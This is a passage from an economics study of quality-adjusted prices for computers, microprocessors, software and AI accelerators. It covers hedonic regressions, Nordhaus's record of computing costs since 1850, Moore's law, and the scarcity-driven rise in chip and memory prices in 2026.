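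The method assumes that the errors in the official indexes followed the same pattern after 1983 as before, and Cummins and Violante call that assumption disputable. If the agencies had become better at adjusting for quality, the equations would correct an error that no longer existed. Replacing the time trend with research spending for ten types of equipment changed the estimated price decline between 1984 and 1997 only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent a year, but this check still relies on Gordon's data for the link between research and quality. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) extends the equipment series to 2024 in the same way, so the assumption must hold for 41 years after Gordon's last observation.

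Official practice changed more slowly, and for microprocessors it changed because the old method had stopped working. Sawyer and So (2017), in *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, reported that the matched-model index for microprocessors in BLS's Producer Price Index, which tracks what producers charge, fell by 33.66 per cent a year between 2000 and 2009 but by only 6.28 per cent a year after that. They attributed the slowdown to a major producer's new pricing behaviour. Adams and Sawyer, in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, describe a market where prices mostly change when one product replaces another, as in the small-cuts case above.

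The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) switched to hedonic estimates for desktop microprocessors with the figures for January 2018. Its regression covers two adjacent quarters at a time and has one dummy variable, for the later quarter (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018). The candidate characteristics include the number of cores, clock speed, power draw and the chip's score on a commercial speed test. BLS tries many combinations and keeps the one that best predicts prices held back from the regression.

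Another BLS account, *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, notes that pooling many periods gives the largest sample but mixes machines that have little in common. Comparing only neighbouring quarters avoids this mixing but gives less precise estimates. The first regression had 81 observations and estimated a quarterly price rise of 0.71 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the data were consistent with both a fall of 11 per cent and a rise of 13 per cent.

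### An index for AI accelerators

No official series isolates the price of AI accelerators. Luduvice and Pinheiro, both economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, built one from Epoch AI's database of accelerator specifications and, where available, release prices. Their regression has the same form as the one for the invented chips and uses three characteristics: the most operations the chip can perform per second, its memory, and its thermal design power, which is roughly the most power it can draw for long periods. The index, set to 1 in 2019, falls from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97 per cent, or about 27 per cent a year.

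Accelerator prices have fallen faster than the price of information and communication technology (ICT) capital did during the ICT boom. Between 1990 and 2001 the quality-adjusted price of ICT capital fell to 23 per cent of its starting level, or by 12.5 per cent a year. The price of accelerators fell to 3.2 per cent of its starting level over 11 years. But ICT is a broad category, and microprocessors are a closer match for accelerators because both are kinds of chip. The official price index for microprocessors fell by 34 per cent a year in the 2000s, faster than accelerator prices.

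The 27 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of characteristics. Luduvice and Pinheiro report three regressions, and the first three rows below convert their year coefficients into index values. The last row is the published index, for which they dropped the tenth of chips that looked most overpriced and reran the regression.

| Characteristics held constant | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 | Average fall per year |
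|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 11.9 | 1 | 1.03 | 20% |
| Operations and memory | 8.8 | 1 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Operations, memory and power | 15.3 | 1 | 0.34 | 29% |
| The same, most overpriced chips removed | 10.7 | 1 | 0.34 | 27% |

All four versions of the index fall by at least 20 per cent a year over the whole period, but they diverge after 2019. With only operations held constant, accelerators were no cheaper in 2024 than in 2019, so the whole decline since then comes from adding memory and power to the regression. In the full regression, doubling a chip's operations adds 22 per cent to its price, while doubling its memory almost triples the price. The memory effect seems too large to come from the cost or usefulness of memory alone. It may partly reflect higher margins, if chips with a lot of memory go to data centres that pay them. The regression would then count some of the margin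 as quality, and the index would fall too fast.

The measured rate of decline also depends on the starting year. Luduvice and Pinheiro stress that the price fell by 27.5 per cent a year between 2018 and 2024, but the published index falls by 19 per cent a year when measured from 2019.

Epoch AI fills in release prices from sources such as news coverage and hardware price archives. Each chip has only one release price, which leaves out later discounts and any premium that buyers pay when chips are scarce. Gordon would have objected, since he wanted transaction prices. The sample also covers only chips that have a price. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own accelerators for internal use and cloud rental, and Epoch AI estimates that some of these chips give the most computing per dollar.

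The database lists more than 170 accelerators, but only 56 of those released since 2013 have prices, and only 53 of these also have all three characteristics. The regression estimates 15 coefficients from these 53 chips, and the published version uses even fewer chips, about four for each year. With overpriced chips included, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2024 price relative to 2019 runs from about 0.18 to 0.66, a fall of between 8 and 29 per cent a year.

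When a year's coefficient is not statistically significant, Luduvice and Pinheiro set it to zero, which returns the index to its 2019 value of 1. They point out that the coefficients for the first and last years are significant, so the 97 per cent does not depend on this rule. The rule does affect the path in between. In the regression with all 53 chips, the estimate for 2022 is 0.95, but its interval runs from 0.38 to 2.4. A steady fall of 27 per cent a year from 2019 would have brought the index to 0.39 by then, which is just inside the interval. An insignificant coefficient means that the data are too thin to show what happened to prices, but setting it to zero records no change. BLS, by contrast, reported its uncertain estimate of 0.71 per cent without altering it.

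Epoch AI provides a simpler cross-check by dividing the total computing performance of the accelerators sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49 per cent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about a third each year. Growth was 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100 per cent a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure supports a rapid fall in price, but it ignores memory and counts every operation as equally valuable. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturers, which overstates those chips' performance per dollar relative to Nvidia's.

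A matched-model index would also capture little of the improvement here. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost 30,000 dollars in 2023, 28,000 in 2024 and 26,000 in 2025, so an index that followed only this chip would have fallen by 7 per cent a year.

### A capital stock without purchases

Luduvice and Pinheiro also use their index to estimate the stock of AI capital. They start from zero in 2012, add each year's investment divided by the price index, and assume that 15.6 per cent of the stock depreciates each year. The stock grows from 15 billion dollars in 2018 to 625 billion in 2024, in 2019 prices. ICT capital took 11 years, from 1990 to 2001, to grow from 90 billion to 529 billion, although, as they note, a stock that starts near zero will always show very high growth rates.

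The investment figures are the weak point because they do not measure hardware purchases. They come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's *AI Index Report* and cover money flowing into AI companies through mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and share offerings. When one company buys another, existing chips change owners but no new ones are added. A start-up may spend most of its venture capital on salaries. When a large cloud company buys accelerators out of its profits, the purchase does not appear in these figures.

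The total seems plausible. At 2024 prices the stock is worth about 210 billion dollars (625 × 0.34), and the accelerators that Epoch AI tracks brought in about 160 billion in 2023 and 2024. But the two figures could be close by accident. The funding data also don't show when the hardware arrived, which matters because chip spending tripled from 39 billion dollars in 2023 to 120 billion in 2024. The price index adds another error. If the true value for 2022 was 0.39 rather than the index's 1, each dollar invested that year bought 2.6 times as much computing as the stock includes. To estimate how AI capital substitutes for other inputs, Luduvice and Pinheiro instead use BEA data on investment in computers and peripherals.

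### When new features look like inflation

Software shows the opposite error. BEA's price index for the software that households buy had fallen by about 5 per cent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose by about 20 per cent, an annual rate of 73 per cent. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) argue in a Federal Reserve Board note, *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, that part of this rise is a measurement error.

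BEA takes the index from BLS, which uses the matched-model method for software and makes no hedonic adjustment. This worked tolerably when software came in numbered versions, because shops cut the price of the old version when a better one came out, but a subscription has no old version to discount. Suppose the vendor of an office package that costs 10 dollars a month adds an AI assistant and raises the fee to 13. If the statistician treats it as the same product, she records inflation of 30 per cent, even if the assistant is worth 3 dollars to customers. Heavier use causes a similar problem. Each request to the assistant uses computing power that the vendor pays for, so the vendor may raise the fee because customers make more requests, and the index then records a larger quantity as a higher price.

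Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of AI models on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4 per cent over four months. They estimate that software prices, before adjusting for quality, rose at an annual rate of 74.3 per cent. If a quarter of the improvement reached consumer software, its quality rose by 9.85 per cent in four months, or 32.6 per cent at an annual rate, and its quality-adjusted price rose at an annual rate of 31 per cent (1.743/1.326 − 1). If half of it did, the quality-adjusted price rose by only 2 per cent.

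The result depends almost entirely on those shares, which are assumptions. Many of the benchmarks test programming or mathematics, and a household that writes letters gains little from either. Barbarino and colleagues treat the benchmark gains as an upper limit. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, since any feature that customers value but the index ignores will appear as inflation.

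Barbarino and colleagues' other correction, which removes accessories from BLS's category, is miscalculated. BLS's category includes flash drives and blank discs, which BEA's does not, and flash drives rose about 70 per cent in price in those months as data centres bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues give these accessories a weight of 30 per cent and subtract their contribution, which reduces the rise in the category from 73 to 52 per cent. But 52 points is only software's contribution to the original basket (0.7 × 74.3). Without accessories, software is the whole basket, and its price rose by 74 per cent. Removing the accessories changes almost nothing because, by the note's own estimates, their prices rose about as fast as software's.

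A related but older problem affects the measured price of business software, which BEA counts as capital. When Cummins and Violante wrote, the official price index for programs that firms develop for themselves followed programmers' pay and the cost of their materials. Such an index misses improvements in how software is written. If new tools let the same programmers write twice as much in a year, the true price of a program would halve, but the index would not change.

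## The record of computing prices

Hedonic regressions need many competing models with known features, so they cannot cover machines as early as the adding machine. A longer record requires choosing a task and working out what it cost at each date. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, did this for calculation, using 253 devices from pencil and paper to the desktop computers of 2006.

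### What a sum has cost since 1850

Nordhaus measured computing speed relative to a person working by hand, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For mechanical calculators he compared addition times. For early computers he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, and for recent ones, scores on standard test programs. His cost includes running costs and a charge for the machine itself, based on 10 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation a year spread over 2,000 working hours.

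A million seconds of hand calculation, about 278 hours of work, cost 458 dollars in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer could do the same amount for about six hundred-billionths of a dollar, so the cost had fallen by a factor of seven trillion. Nearly all of that came after 1945:

| Period | Fall in the cost of a standard computation, per year, after inflation |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
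| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

Nordhaus gives these rates in natural logarithms, and the table converts them, so the 74 per cent he reports for 1985–95 appears as 52.

A series that links one yardstick to the next for 150 years could drift. To check, Nordhaus had an ordinary 1.7 GHz computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took just over six minutes. In this direct test the machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person, while the linked series put it at 410 billion times, so the drift is small. The early data are much weaker, since estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. The series also leaves out software and everything a computer does besides calculate.

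BEA's official price index for personal computers fell by 25 per cent a year after inflation between 1990 and 2004, more slowly than Nordhaus's cost of computing, which fell by 44 per cent a year between 1990 and 2002. He gives two reasons for the difference. The official indexes priced a computer's components instead of its performance, and a computer is more than a calculating device. In late 2005 a Dell desktop computer cost 809 dollars, and the processor inside it cost 218. The disk, ports, case and assembly made up most of the rest, and their prices were probably falling more slowly. A firm buying capital goods pays for the whole computer, so Nordhaus's series probably overstates how fast computers became cheaper as capital goods.

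### From Moore's law to a lower price

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years.

The law mentions neither price nor speed. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects it to price through an identity:

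$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}.$$

Chip makers improve their factories in steps called technology nodes. Each node used to make the smallest feature on a chip 30 per cent narrower, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). New nodes also made silicon more expensive to process, but chip makers offset this by occasionally moving to larger wafers, the discs from which they cut chips. The cost per area therefore hardly changed over long periods, and each node halved the cost of a transistor. Nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s, which implies that the cost fell by 21 per cent a year, and then every two years, which implies 29 per cent.

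A 30 per cent shorter transistor also switches in 30 per cent less time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run about 40 per cent faster. Each transistor uses half the power, so a chip with twice as many in the same area gets no hotter. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling. If a chip's work is proportional to its number of transistors times its clock rate, each node cuts the cost of a computation to 0.5/1.4, or 36 per cent of its earlier level. If nodes are two years apart, the cost falls by 40 per cent a year, close to what Nordhaus measured for the years after 1995.

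Transistors continued to shrink after about 2004, but their power use no longer fell in proportion, and chips packed with them became too hot to cool cheaply. Clock rates stalled near 4 GHz. Intel and its rivals used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip, which helps only if software can divide its work among them. If a program takes 100 seconds on one core and 10 of those seconds are work that must be done in sequence, four cores can finish it in 32.5 seconds and sixteen in 15.6, but no number of cores can finish it in under 10.

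Flamm traced the effect in the scores of Intel desktop processors on benchmarks from the non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). On single-task tests of whole-number arithmetic, performance rose by 58 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000, 33 per cent between 2000 and 2004, and 17 per cent between 2005 and 2016. When the chips ran many copies of the tasks at once, performance rose by about 25 per cent a year in the last period.

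The fall in cost per transistor later slowed. The industry had expected to move to larger wafers around 2012, but never did. Designers who pay other companies to make their chips complained that transistors were no longer getting cheaper, and the graphics-chip makers Nvidia and AMD skipped a node, going five years without moving to a new generation of manufacturing. Intel maintained that its costs were still falling fast. In 2015 it projected costs for its next node that implied a fall of 21 per cent a year, but the node arrived two years late, and Flamm calculates that the same reduction over the longer period works out to 9.7 per cent a year.

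### Did chip prices slow down?

The decline in the official index slowed abruptly. By Flamm's calculation, BLS's producer price index for microprocessors fell by 49 per cent a year between late 1999 and late 2004, by 11 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, and by 3 per cent a year between 2011 and early 2015. BLS then stopped publishing it, apparently for confidentiality reasons.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the index greatly overstates the slowdown, because Intel largely stopped cutting the posted prices of its older chips. Intel cut the price of every chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did the same for about 60 per cent of the chips launched between 2004 and 2009 and about 20 per cent of later ones. Nobody outside Intel knows whether big customers paid the posted prices. Either way, an index that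 follows each chip's posted price through its life shows almost no change, as in the example of the six invented chips with small price cuts.

Byrne and colleagues ran a hedonic regression using SPEC scores to measure chip quality, and they argue for using only prices from early in a chip's life. Their preferred index fell by 42 per cent a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by 6 per cent a year.

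Flamm collected Intel's price lists over two decades and ran hedonic regressions too, but he held constant a long list of technical features, including clock rate, the number of cores, built-in memory, graphics and power. He also ran them on prices from internet retailers up to 2010. These are the yearly falls:

| Period | Official index | Flamm, Intel's list prices | Flamm, internet retail prices |
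|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| Nov 2010 – Jul 2014 | 4% | 3.5% | – |

Much of the disagreement is over what the regression holds constant. Byrne and colleagues object that technical features stopped tracking performance after 2004, when clock rates stalled and chips improved in other ways. When they replaced the SPEC scores in their own regression with technical features, the decline in their index also slowed sharply.

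Flamm replies that a regression on performance alone is biased, because chips with higher scores also tend to have features that are costly to make and that the scores do not capture. The whole premium is then attributed to speed, which exaggerates how much better later, faster chips are. In his example of an artificial market, the quality-adjusted price fell by exactly 10 dollars, but a regression on speed alone put the fall at 75 dollars. This shows that the error is possible, but not that it is large for Intel's chips.

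Flamm's own index has a weakness that he does not resolve. He compares each price list with the next and includes every chip on both, old and new. When few chips enter or leave, the result must be close to a matched-model index. The two were close after 2010, when his matched-model index fell by 2.3 per cent a year and his hedonic index by 3.5 per cent. If Intel's posted prices for old chips had become uninformative, the problem affected both indexes.

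A cruder calculation avoids the choice of regression. Byrne and colleagues report that the average posted price of newly launched chips fell by 11 per cent a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end. On tests that reward extra cores, performance rose by 41 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004 and by 29 per cent a year between 2004 and 2013. The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by about 37 per cent a year in the earlier period and 31 per cent in the later one. Using Flamm's figure of 17 per cent for annual performance growth on single tasks would make the later decline 24 per cent. These numbers support a slowdown, though a much milder one than the official index shows.

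Evidence from other kinds of chip supports Flamm. The Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, fell by 38 per cent a year between 2005 and 2011 and then rose by 2 per cent a year until 2016. These are contract prices, so Intel's pricing habits cannot explain the change. By 2011, however, three companies made more than 80 per cent of the world's DRAM, so higher margins may account for part of the change.

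In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching SPEC scores to processors' prices. Converted from the base-10 logarithms they report, the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 36 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005, by 19 per cent between 2005 and 2015, and by 3 per cent between 2015 and 2022. The last figure would be larger without one of their four tests, which measures how fast a chip completes a single task in scientific arithmetic. The cost rose by 15 per cent a year on that test and fell by 5 to 11 per cent a year on the other three. Their figure for 2005–15 is close to the average of 17 per cent a year that Flamm's list-price index implies for 2004–14, although most of the fall in his index came before 2010.

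Chip prices affect the relative price of capital only indirectly. As Byrne and colleagues point out, a chip is mostly an intermediate input, a part that another manufacturer builds into a finished product. Firms invest in the computer or server, so a cheaper chip lowers the relative price of capital only if it lowers the price of the machine.

### Computers in the national accounts

BEA's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* is a quality-adjusted price index for the computers that US households, firms and governments buy. Averaging its quarterly changes, which BEA states at annual rates, gives these figures by decade:

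| Decade | Average change in computer prices, per year |
|---|---|
| 1980s | −13% |
| 1990s | −19% |
| 2000s | −13% |
| 2010s | −3% |

The price of computers fell to about an eighth of its starting level in the 1990s, with the fastest decline, around 30 per cent a year, in 1998. It fell by little more than a quarter over the whole of the 2010s and has roughly stopped falling since 2021. These are nominal prices, and consumer prices were rising, so computer prices fell somewhat faster relative to consumer goods.

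The timing resembles that of the official chip index. Both indexes may have recorded a real slowdown, or both may have missed improvements in quality. If processors were still becoming 42 per cent cheaper each year and made up 27 per cent of a computer's cost, as in the 2005 Dell, they alone would have lowered the price of a computer by about 11 per cent a year, but the official computer index fell by only 3 per cent. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne and colleagues acknowledged this new puzzle and suspected that the computer index might have its own measurement problems. A simpler explanation is that they overestimated the fall in chip prices. If processor prices fell by 6 per cent a year, the official figure for 2009–13, they would have lowered the price of a computer by less than 2 per cent a year, which is much closer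 to the official computer index.

### Performance per dollar of AI accelerators

The fall in computing costs slowed less for graphics processors, from which AI accelerators developed, than for ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computing on graphics processors fell by 28 per cent a year between 2006 and 2015 and by 17 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022. How much that lowered the price of computing as a whole depends on how much work moved to graphics processors, which nobody had measured. The combined cost fell by about 4 per cent a year after 2015 if they had a weight of 5 per cent in all computing by 2022, and by about 17 per cent a year if they had a weight of 50 per cent.

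For AI accelerators, Epoch AI's November 2026 update keeps the estimate that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66. This implies that prices fell by about a third a year, somewhat faster than the 27 per cent in Luduvice and Pinheiro's hedonic index. The estimate comes from a trend line through twelve quarters. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives 40 per cent a year, because average performance per dollar was slightly lower in the middle of 2023 than at the start of the year and rose steeply only after mid-2024.

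Average performance per dollar improves mainly when buyers switch to newer chips. In the second quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 accounted for about 70 per cent of spending. At the end of 2025, the newer GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79 per cent, and offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, respectively. Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the H100's, though Epoch AI counts it at Google's own cost.

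These figures all measure peak performance, the most operations per second a chip can do according to its specification. Epoch AI multiplies this rate by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on, so a chip doesn't score higher just for doing more operations on shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit numbers throughout, although AI training now mostly uses shorter ones, which chips process faster. Both measures include only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

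Delivered performance is the speed a chip reaches on an actual job, and it can grow more slowly than peak performance. Suppose a new chip costs the same as the old one and has twice its peak speed, but can fetch data from memory only 1.5 times as fast. A job that spends its time waiting for data runs 1.5 times as fast, so the price of the work done falls by a third while the price of peak performance halves. The data centre's networking and the quality of the software can widen or narrow this gap. No series tracks delivered performance across all the chips sold.

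A firm that uses AI without owning chips pays for a model's output. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled prices for running language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, or 80 to 90 per cent. If chips contributed a factor of 1.5, then better algorithms, smaller models, fuller use of the hardware and changes in sellers' margins together contributed a factor of between three and seven. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on these tests has come from using more expensive models, so a user who always wants the newest model may see no saving.

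The relative price of capital includes the price of the accelerators that run a model, which are capital goods, but not the price of the model's answers, which are a service.

### A fast fall in a small part of investment

Even a fall of 30 per cent a year in the price of computing need not move the price of capital very much. The table in the opening section implies that between 1929 and 2025 the price of business equipment fell by about 1.2 per cent a year relative to consumer goods, while that of business structures rose by about 1.1 per cent a year. Computers are a small part of the total, so they have a small weight in the price index:

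$$\hat p = s_1\hat p_1 + s_2\hat p_2 + s_3\hat p_3,$$

where $\hat p$ is the yearly change in the price of all capital goods, $s_1$ is the first good's share of spending and $\hat p_1$ the change in its price, and so on. Here is an example with invented shares and with price changes relative to consumer goods:

| | Share of investment | Price change in a year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 5% | −30% | −1.50 points |
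| Other equipment and software | 55% | −1% | −0.55 points |
| Structures | 40% | +1% | +0.40 points |
| All capital goods | 100% | −1.65% | −1.65 points |

The price of capital as a whole falls by less than 2 per cent a year, and computers account for almost all of the fall. If their price had not changed, the fall would have been only 0.15 per cent. Although computers' share is small, errors in measuring their prices can therefore have a large effect on the total. If computer prices actually fall by 30 per cent a year but the official index records a fall of 3 per cent, measured capital prices fall by 0.3 per cent a year instead of 1.65, and measured real investment grows about 1.4 points a year too slowly.

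The result also depends on how firms respond. If they bought the same quantities every year, computers that cost 5 dollars out of 100 would cost 14 cents after ten years, and the whole basket would be only 6 per cent cheaper. Further changes in computer prices would then hardly affect the total. If firms buy enough extra computers to keep computers' share of spending at 5 per cent, the index falls by 15 per cent over the decade. BEA's chain-type indexes update their weights continually for this reason.

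Nordhaus makes a related calculation for the capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of US capital in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. At his rates for the decade after 1945 and the decade around 2000, falling computing costs lowered the average cost of capital by roughly 0.04 percentage points a year in the 1940s and about 1 point a year around 2000. Computing was improving almost as quickly in the earlier decade, but it was too small a share of capital to lower the average cost much.

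## When the price stops following the technology

The price of the computers and related equipment that US firms buy fell every year from 1959 to 2013, by a factor of about 8,000 in all, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). It then barely moved until 2021, when the index was 97.8 (2017 = 100). By 2025 it had risen to 103.7. A wider index that also covers the computers bought by households and government, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic purchases* (2026), was 95.7 in 2021 and 95.3 in 2025.

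The increase then sped up. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly figures, the business index rose from 102.7 in early 2025 to 104.3 at the end of that year and 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Two thirds of this 5 per cent rise came in the last quarter. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*).

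These are dollar prices. Consumer prices rose much faster than computer prices between 2021 and 2025, so computers still became cheaper relative to consumer goods. Even during 2025, the business index rose at an annual rate of only about 2 per cent. The relative price of computers began to rise at the start of 2026.

Households had a similar experience. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, find that consumer video and information equipment became 6.5 per cent cheaper each year between 2015 and 2019, but 12.2 per cent more expensive in the year to July 2026. The measurement error in software prices described earlier probably explains some of that swing, because BEA puts consumer software in this category. Software and accessories make up roughly half of the category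 by weight, and O'Trakoun reports that their price rose 14.5 per cent in the year to May. If it rose as fast in the year to July, prices in the rest of the category rose about 10 per cent.

In the q model, a 2 per cent rise in the relative price of computers means that $q$ has fallen by 2 per cent, so the technology for making computers has worsened relative to the technology for making consumer goods. Chip makers still know how to make chips, so at least one of the model's premises must have failed.

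### Better chips at higher prices

Suppose factories can make 100 chips a month. Each chip does one unit of work and costs 1,000 dollars to make, and competition holds the price at 1,000 dollars. Buyers spend 100,000 dollars a month. Engineers then design a chip that does 1.5 units of work at the same production cost, so the cost of a unit of work falls by a third, to 667 dollars. With enough factories, the price of a unit of work would also fall to 667 dollars.

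Now suppose AI companies enter the market and double total spending to 200,000 dollars a month before anyone can build another factory. The factories still turn out 100 chips, which do 150 units of work, so the price of a unit of work settles at 200,000/150, or 1,333 dollars. The price has risen by a third even though the cost of producing a unit of work has fallen by a third, and the makers sell each chip for 1,000 dollars more than it cost them. An economist who inferred $q$ from the price would conclude that it had fallen by a quarter, although the same resources now yield 50 per cent more computing.

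The price equation from the two-industry model needs one more term. Write $m_i$ for the ratio of price to unit production cost in capital goods and $m_c$ for the same ratio in consumer goods. Then

$$\frac{p_i}{p_c} = \frac{m_i}{m_c}\cdot\frac{A_c}{A_i}.$$

If the relative cost of making computers falls by 10 per cent and their relative price rises by 2 per cent, $m_i/m_c$ must have risen by about 13 per cent (1.02/0.90). Other combinations of changes in relative cost and $m_i/m_c$ would produce the same price rise, so we cannot tell from the price alone which one occurred.

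A high $m_i$ can come from scarcity or from market power. When factories are full, even a seller with no market power earns more than cost, and economists call the excess a scarcity rent. When a few firms dominate, they may also hold back output to keep prices up, and the excess is a markup in the usual sense. Three companies make almost all of the world's advanced memory (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). We could not tell from prices alone whether a company was unable to build factories fast enough or chose not to build them.

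The chip in that title is the best evidence that scarcity raised prices in 2026. It is a plain laptop memory chip whose design has not changed, so its price needs no quality adjustment. That price had more than doubled in a year and had set a record for nineteen months in a row. Rojas attributes the rise to the three makers shifting production towards memory for AI. JPMorgan Chase estimates that the prices of some memory chips will rise by as much as 400 per cent between 2024 and the end of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026).

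Increases of that size are easier to understand when buyers hardly respond to price. Suppose buyers want 20 per cent more memory at the old price than factories can make. If each 1 per cent rise in price cuts demand by 1 per cent, a 20 per cent rise balances the market. If it cuts demand by only a quarter of 1 per cent, the price has to roughly double ($1.2^4 = 2.07$). Data centres seem closer to the second case. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a builders' association, says in Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) that they accept higher prices as long as their projects stay on schedule.

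The increases are largest for components and smaller for finished machines, as one would expect if the shortage is in components:

| Goods | Price change over a year | Year ending |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment bought by US firms | +5% | First quarter 2026 |
| Computers and related equipment, US producers' prices | +7.8% | February 2026 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components, US producers' prices | +26% | April 2026 |
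| Basic laptop memory chip | More than +100% | October 2026 |

Prices were rising quickly and the dates differ, so the gap between the first and last rows is partly due to timing. The two producer price increases O'Trakoun reports were the largest in records going back to 1995 for computers and 1984 for components.

Quantities help to tell demand from supply. Technical progress in making computers should lower their price and raise the number firms buy, while a demand boom should raise both. Real business investment in computers was 65.4 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross private domestic investment* (2026), while the price was 5 per cent higher. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that this investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter,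 again with rising prices. If the price index misses some improvement in quality, the true quantity grew even faster, and the true price still rose unless the error is larger than the measured increase.

Fisher found the opposite in US data up to 1998, where equipment prices fell fastest during investment booms. In 2026, demand exceeded what factories could make.

The evidence suggests that reduced supply is raising the price of personal computers. Global shipments fell 20 per cent in a year (Hale 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*), while prices rose. PC makers compete with data centres for output from the same memory factories, so AI demand reduces the supply of PCs.

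Scarcity has spread to goods that involve little computing. O'Trakoun finds that the price of switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, has been rising by more than 10 per cent a year because data centres need power, and that turbine and engine prices have also begun rising faster. Switchgear and turbines are capital goods, so the boom also raises the relative price of capital outside computing.

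When scarcity raises the price of a chip, the firm that buys it gets less computing for the consumption its owners give up. The world uses no more labour and materials to make the chip than before, so the extra payment moves income from buyers to sellers, and out of the country if the seller is abroad. The relative price therefore remains a good guide to what an American firm can buy, even in years when it doesn't track technology well.

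### Tariffs, the dollar and import prices

Tariffs pushed up the prices of many goods, but video and information equipment has been largely free of them, even though the United States imports most of its computing equipment. Mehrotra and Waugh therefore exclude it from their estimate that in July 2026 tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. They calculate separately that the equipment's swing from falling to rising prices adds about 0.4 points.

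In January 2026 the US government put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of advanced logic chips but exempted those imported for US data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the country imported 143.2 billion dollars' worth of computer processing units in the first half of the year and that importers paid almost none of the duty on them. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

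Import price indexes give a cleaner test, because they measure what foreign sellers charge before any duty. If tariffs were the main cause, these indexes would stay flat, or fall as sellers cut their margins to keep customers. Instead, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* (2026) rose 11 per cent from June to October 2026. The bureau's companion index, which leaves out semiconductors, rose 9.5 per cent.

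The economist Menzie Chinn reports in Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) that US import prices of semiconductors rose by 33 per cent in logarithms (39 per cent in ordinary terms) between January and October, even though the dollar was getting stronger. He cites an estimate that about 35 per cent of a change in the exchange rate eventually reaches US import prices, so a dollar 10 per cent stronger should lower them by about 3.5 per cent.

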